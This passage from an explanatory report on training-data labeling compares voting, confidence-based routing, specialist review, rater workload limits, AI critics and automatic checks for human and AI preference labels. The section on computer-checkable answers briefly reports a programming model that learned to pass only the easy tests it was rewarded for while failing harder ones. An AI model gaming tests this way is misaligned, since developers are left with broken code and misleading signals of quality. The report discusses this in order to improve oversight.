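Real votes tend to help less than this arithmetic suggests. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), crowd workers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time. A majority vote of five independent raters with that accuracy would be right about 90 percent of the time, but the actual majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6 percent of the time. The raters evidently often misjudged the same sentences. If everyone makes the same mistake on 15 percent of items, adding votes cannot raise accuracy above 85 percent.

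Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern on a test in which people looked for deception. Individuals and majority votes of up to three people were both right 73.3 percent of the time. If people's errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 82 percent of the time. The test had only 60 items, so the exact figures are uncertain.

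Repeated votes are also a questionable use of money when the labels will train a reward model, because training averages across pairs. With 20 percent random errors, 3,000 single labels on different pairs carry about as much information as 1,080 perfect ones. Using the same 3,000 labels to collect three votes on each of 1,000 pairs gives the equivalent of about 630. Repeated votes make more sense when each answer matters individually, as with gold items, or when new pairs are expensive.

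The choice of which responses to compare also matters. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports experiments in which pairing responses as in a Swiss tournament, with a preference for informative comparisons, clearly beat random pairing on small budgets. Weighting votes by each rater's estimated reliability, as Dawid-Skene does, can also produce more accurate labels from the same votes, provided that raters don't share their errors.

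### Sending each item to a suitable judge

Routing usually means that an AI model labels most items and people label the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on *Hybrid Preferences* by Miranda and colleagues (2024), which divides preference labels this way. They look for comparisons where the AI label is probably wrong. A small model estimates the probability p that a person prefers response A, and several larger models make their own estimates, which average μ. The expected squared error of the small model's label is:

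μ × (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) × p²

If the small model's p is 0.9 and the other models also average 0.9, the expected error is 0.09. If the others average 0.3, the expected error is 0.57, and the comparison is a better candidate for a human label. Judging difficulty this way takes no human time, only the compute to run the models.

Human labels on 20 percent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels when the method also gave priority to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the AI predicted badly. But the preferences were synthetic and the "human" labels came straight from the dataset, so the test did not cover labelers who were tired, rushed or working outside their field. The labels also recorded tastes rather than facts.

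Jain and colleagues tested routing with real raters. They ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. The AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time, well above the human majority's accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

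That is about 30 more correct labels. In later experiments on low-confidence sentences, raters completed about 14 ratings an hour. At that rate, 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take roughly 108 hours, or 3.6 hours per additional correct label. Having people rate all 1,918 sentences would have taken several times as long and produced a worse result.

Routing an item to a person doesn't help if that person doesn't know the answer either. Across eight sets of tasks, including graduate-level science questions, Xu and colleagues found that routing raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on 8.9 percent of items, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78 percent. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The raters were ordinary Prolific participants, so the result is weak evidence about routing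 to specialists.

Medical screening is a more favorable setting because most cases are normal. In the study *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides*, an AI system classed nearly 70 percent of cervical slides as negative, and cytologists agreed on 98.27 percent of those. The roughly 500 slides on which they disagreed showed mild or uncertain abnormalities. A laboratory that accepted those misses could spend its specialists' time on the other 30 percent of slides.

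Preference labels carry a further risk because AI judges lean slightly toward crowd workers' choices. Several models may all favor the friendly response about warfarin and ibuprofen with high confidence, and the item would then never reach a pharmacist. A vendor can check for this by sending pharmacists a random sample of the items it considers easy. Checking 5 percent of the 600 easy questions in the example would cost $180 a day.

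Sending a hard question to a generalist does more harm than sending an easy one to a pharmacist, which wastes $5. If sorting sends a quarter of the 400 hard questions to generalists, the number of correct labels falls from 900 to 870, or to 845 if generalists tend to choose the wrong answer on those questions. A skip option, ideally with a bonus that makes honest skipping worthwhile, lets raters catch some of these errors.

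The cheapest well-matched labeler for a question may be the user who asked it. To filter out careless users, Cai and Li propose showing users responses from a stronger and a weaker model and estimating how attentive they are from how often they choose the stronger model's response. If attentive users choose it 70 percent of the time, a user who chooses it 52 percent of the time is probably clicking almost at random. But a user who judges only by polish may also look attentive, because the stronger model's responses are probably more polished.

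### Settling disagreements

In the example, the two generalists disagree on 300 questions, and the pharmacist reviews only those. The method fails when both generalists choose the wrong response, which happens on 70 questions if their errors are random and on 175 if they tend to favor the wrong response.

Specialists can catch errors by discussing cases that they would miss by voting. In Krause and colleagues' study, the majority vote of three retina specialists missed about 12 percent of the cases that they later agreed, after discussion, were moderate or worse.

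Discussing disagreements takes specialist time. In the ClinAlign project, three physicians split two to one on 44.8 percent of 7,034 pairs. If all three had discussed each split for five minutes, that would have taken about 790 hours of physicians' time, more than the 632 hours the project paid for. It would have cost about $19,000 at the project's rate of $24 an hour. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, and at that top rate the same discussions would cost $394,000. A vendor can reduce the cost by limiting discussion to factual disputes, since more discussion won't settle differences in taste.

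AI models can hold such discussions far more cheaply. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 items in finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labeled. Working alone, four models from 2024 and early 2025 matched the experts 64 to 69 percent of the time on average. They matched 84 to 87 percent of the time on contracts but only 43 to 47 percent on the other legal task. Asking a model to reason step by step generally made it slightly less accurate.

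When three models disagreed, each received the others' reasons and labeled the item again, up to twice. Accuracy rose on all five datasets, and the models ended in nearly perfect agreement. But they still failed to adopt many correct answers that one of them had given at the start. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its label even when it was wrong. As with the meetings at GlobalLogic, agreement after discussion is weak evidence that the label is correct.

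### Limits on daily workload

In the United States, a person who screens cervical smears for signs of cancer may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories they work for. The limit comes from a 1988 law, which Congress passed after newspapers reported that overworked screeners, some paid by the slide, had missed cancers.

The rule, as quoted in a comment from the cytology society ASCT (2012), also requires a supervisor to set a lower personal limit for any screener whose performance calls for one, and to reassess it at least every six months. The daily limit of 100 slides "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". *Informatics applied to cytology* also gives an hourly maximum of 12.5 slides, or one every 4.8 minutes. An hourly limit is meant to prevent rushing, while a daily limit is mainly meant to prevent fatigue.

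It is hard to tell whether the cap works, because the same regulations also require laboratories to recheck at least 10 percent of the slides a screener calls negative. Either rule could explain a fall in missed cancers. The limit is also partly conventional. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, regulators set the maximum at 200 slides for one machine-assisted system in 2003 and at 170 for a competing one five years later. If a tool changes how much of each slide a person has to look at, the same number of slides is a different amount of work.

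An equivalent limit for AI raters would have to use working hours or weight each type of task by the time it needs. Slides are similar enough to count, but one rating task may take ten seconds and the next two hours. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, gives a formula that adjusts a limit of 80 slides for the hours a person spends examining them, excluding breaks and other duties. Someone who examines slides for five hours could examine up to 50.

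Vendors could set a limit for each rater by testing how the rater's accuracy on gold items changes with speed. They would also need to share records, since many raters work for several platforms, and traded accounts would make those records unreliable. Raters paid by the task would have a reason to evade the limit because it would cut their income.

More time is expensive, but it can be good value on hard items. The pharmacist in the speed-accuracy example costs $60 an hour. Extending the limit on the hard item from two minutes to four costs $2 and raises accuracy by about 10 points, which works out to about $21 per additional correct label. Extending it from four minutes to eight costs about $124 per additional correct label, because accuracy has nearly leveled off.

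### AI tools that help raters

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to help raters find errors rather than replace the raters. They trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one, which gave the researchers known errors to test against. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT against a reward model fitted to these rankings.

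CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular software libraries. The contractors could decline tasks but declined only 4 percent, mostly because the tasks were broken or not in English, so the option did little to reveal which of these experienced programmers lacked the relevant knowledge.

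The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view and substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Second raters who saw no critique did so for 6 percent of the answers first rated flawless.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Part of the difference comes from selecting suspicious answers, which is useful in itself, and part may come from reviewers who believed a mistaken critique. CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could introduce consistent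 new biases into the labels. They did not test whether using CriticGPT led to a better final model.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly raters defer to AI. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowd workers labeled the themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination, some with suggestions from a model. A majority of workers chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen when they saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent when they did.

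GPT-4's suggestions made workers more confident but saved no time. Workers took 54 seconds per item without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the increase. These labels have no correct answer, so the workers may have been right to change their minds, but their opinions were no longer independent. Schroeder and colleagues did not test specialists.

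The effect of AI assistance depends on what the tool shows raters. Jain and colleagues divided raters among nine kinds of assistance and an unassisted group, all working on sentences where the AI was unsure. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from sources raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Average accuracy with this evidence was 73.3 percent, compared with 69.3 percent without assistance.

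*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) proposes showing people two conflicting AI answers so that they don't simply accept one. In Jain and colleagues' version, two opposing arguments prevented excessive trust but didn't improve accuracy.

Adding the quoted evidence to routing raised overall accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. But the assisted ratings came from a later round, when some of the raters had more practice. In a still later round, the accuracy of individual raters working without help on the full set was 82.7 percent, up from 75.1 percent at the start, and the quoted evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy. Keeping experienced raters may therefore be worth more than a better tool, and a vendor that loses them to burnout has to pay for their replacements to get the same practice.

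### A few human labels and millions of AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined AI labels with human checking on a much larger scale. The researchers gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a small share of them over about nine months. AI models labeled other pairs after seeing similar ones that people had checked. The researchers repeatedly trained a reward model, found pairs it got wrong, and collected more labels on similar pairs. In the final stage, reward models and AI judges filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

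To see which parts mattered, the researchers compared several methods in the first round. Filtering by AI alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, the benefit depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators could use | Gain in benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
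| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, under strict rules | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different set of pairs, and models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point difference could be chance. The 3.2-point difference is more convincing, and suggests that raters who can look things up produce much better labels than those who judge by reading alone, as raters with short deadlines have to.

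The resulting reward models were also less likely to favor a wrong answer because of its style. One part of RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a wrong one written in a more attractive style. Of nine earlier reward models, four scored below 50 percent, which means they usually preferred the wrong answer. The two best new models scored 86.5 and 93.5 percent. The researchers did not isolate which part of the process caused this improvement.

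Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the cost of a human-checked pair at $0.10 to $0.70, which is probably too low for a vendor's budget because some of the researchers labeled pairs without pay. Their sample budget of $50,000 is also too low, because 50,000 human labels at 50 cents and 500,000 AI labels at 5 cents would use all of it and leave nothing for the several million further pairs at a cent each. And few of the labels required specialists. The researchers report that people without the relevant expertise couldn't easily judge some pairs, and that AI models with search tools were the only practical option unless they paid for experts.

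*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) suggests another way to use limited expert time. AI models used a small amount of expert feedback on difficult cases to revise a set of labeling rules until it worked better than rules that experts had written by hand. An hour of a pharmacist's time may be better spent improving the instructions for thousands of labels than producing ten more labels.

### Answers that a computer can check

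For some questions, a developer can replace the rater's judgment with a test. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known solution or run code to see whether it works. A proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the results of these checks, and repeating them costs very little. If a programmer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour writing tests and the developer runs them on 1,000 responses, the programmer's time costs 5 cents per response.

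A specialist still has to design the tests carefully. Wen and colleagues rewarded a programming model only for passing the two easiest tests, and it learned to write code that failed harder ones. Someone also has to confirm that a formal theorem expresses the claim the user wanted to prove.

Most requests are harder to test than those about coding or mathematics. In the Skywork collection, 32.7 percent of requests were about coding and 7.5 percent about mathematics, while 40.4 percent sought information and 10.9 percent sought advice. Software could look up warfarin and ibuprofen in a drug interaction database and flag response B. It would have more trouble determining whether the advice suits a particular patient, or detecting that the answer omits a necessary question about kidney disease. Automatic checks can therefore do part of the work and give specialists more time for these judgments.

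### Matching the remedy to the failure

When qualified raters have too little time, a longer time limit improves labels more than extra votes do. On the pharmacist's hard item, the majority of three independent two-minute labels is right 86 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for one pharmacist who takes the full six minutes. The gap is wider if haste pushes all three toward the more polished response. Search tools and an AI critic can also save time if raters look at the evidence instead of copying the verdict.

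If the rater lacks the knowledge, the vendor should move the item to someone who has it. If a search can settle the question, giving the rater more time and good sources may be cheaper. Voting is worth considering only when raters' accuracy on that kind of question is well above 50 percent, and the vendor has to measure that accuracy with gold items in the subject.

Catching errors that raters or models share requires a check independent of those raters and models. Voting, discussion among similar raters and routing by AI confidence can all leave these errors in place. Specialists' labels on a random sample, including items on which everyone agreed, can reveal them, as can automatic tests where they exist. An AI critic helps only if it can catch errors the raters miss.

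Better matching can also relieve time pressure. If generalists take the 600 questions they can answer by searching, the eight pharmacists have 9.6 minutes for each of the other 400, instead of less than four minutes for each of the 1,000.
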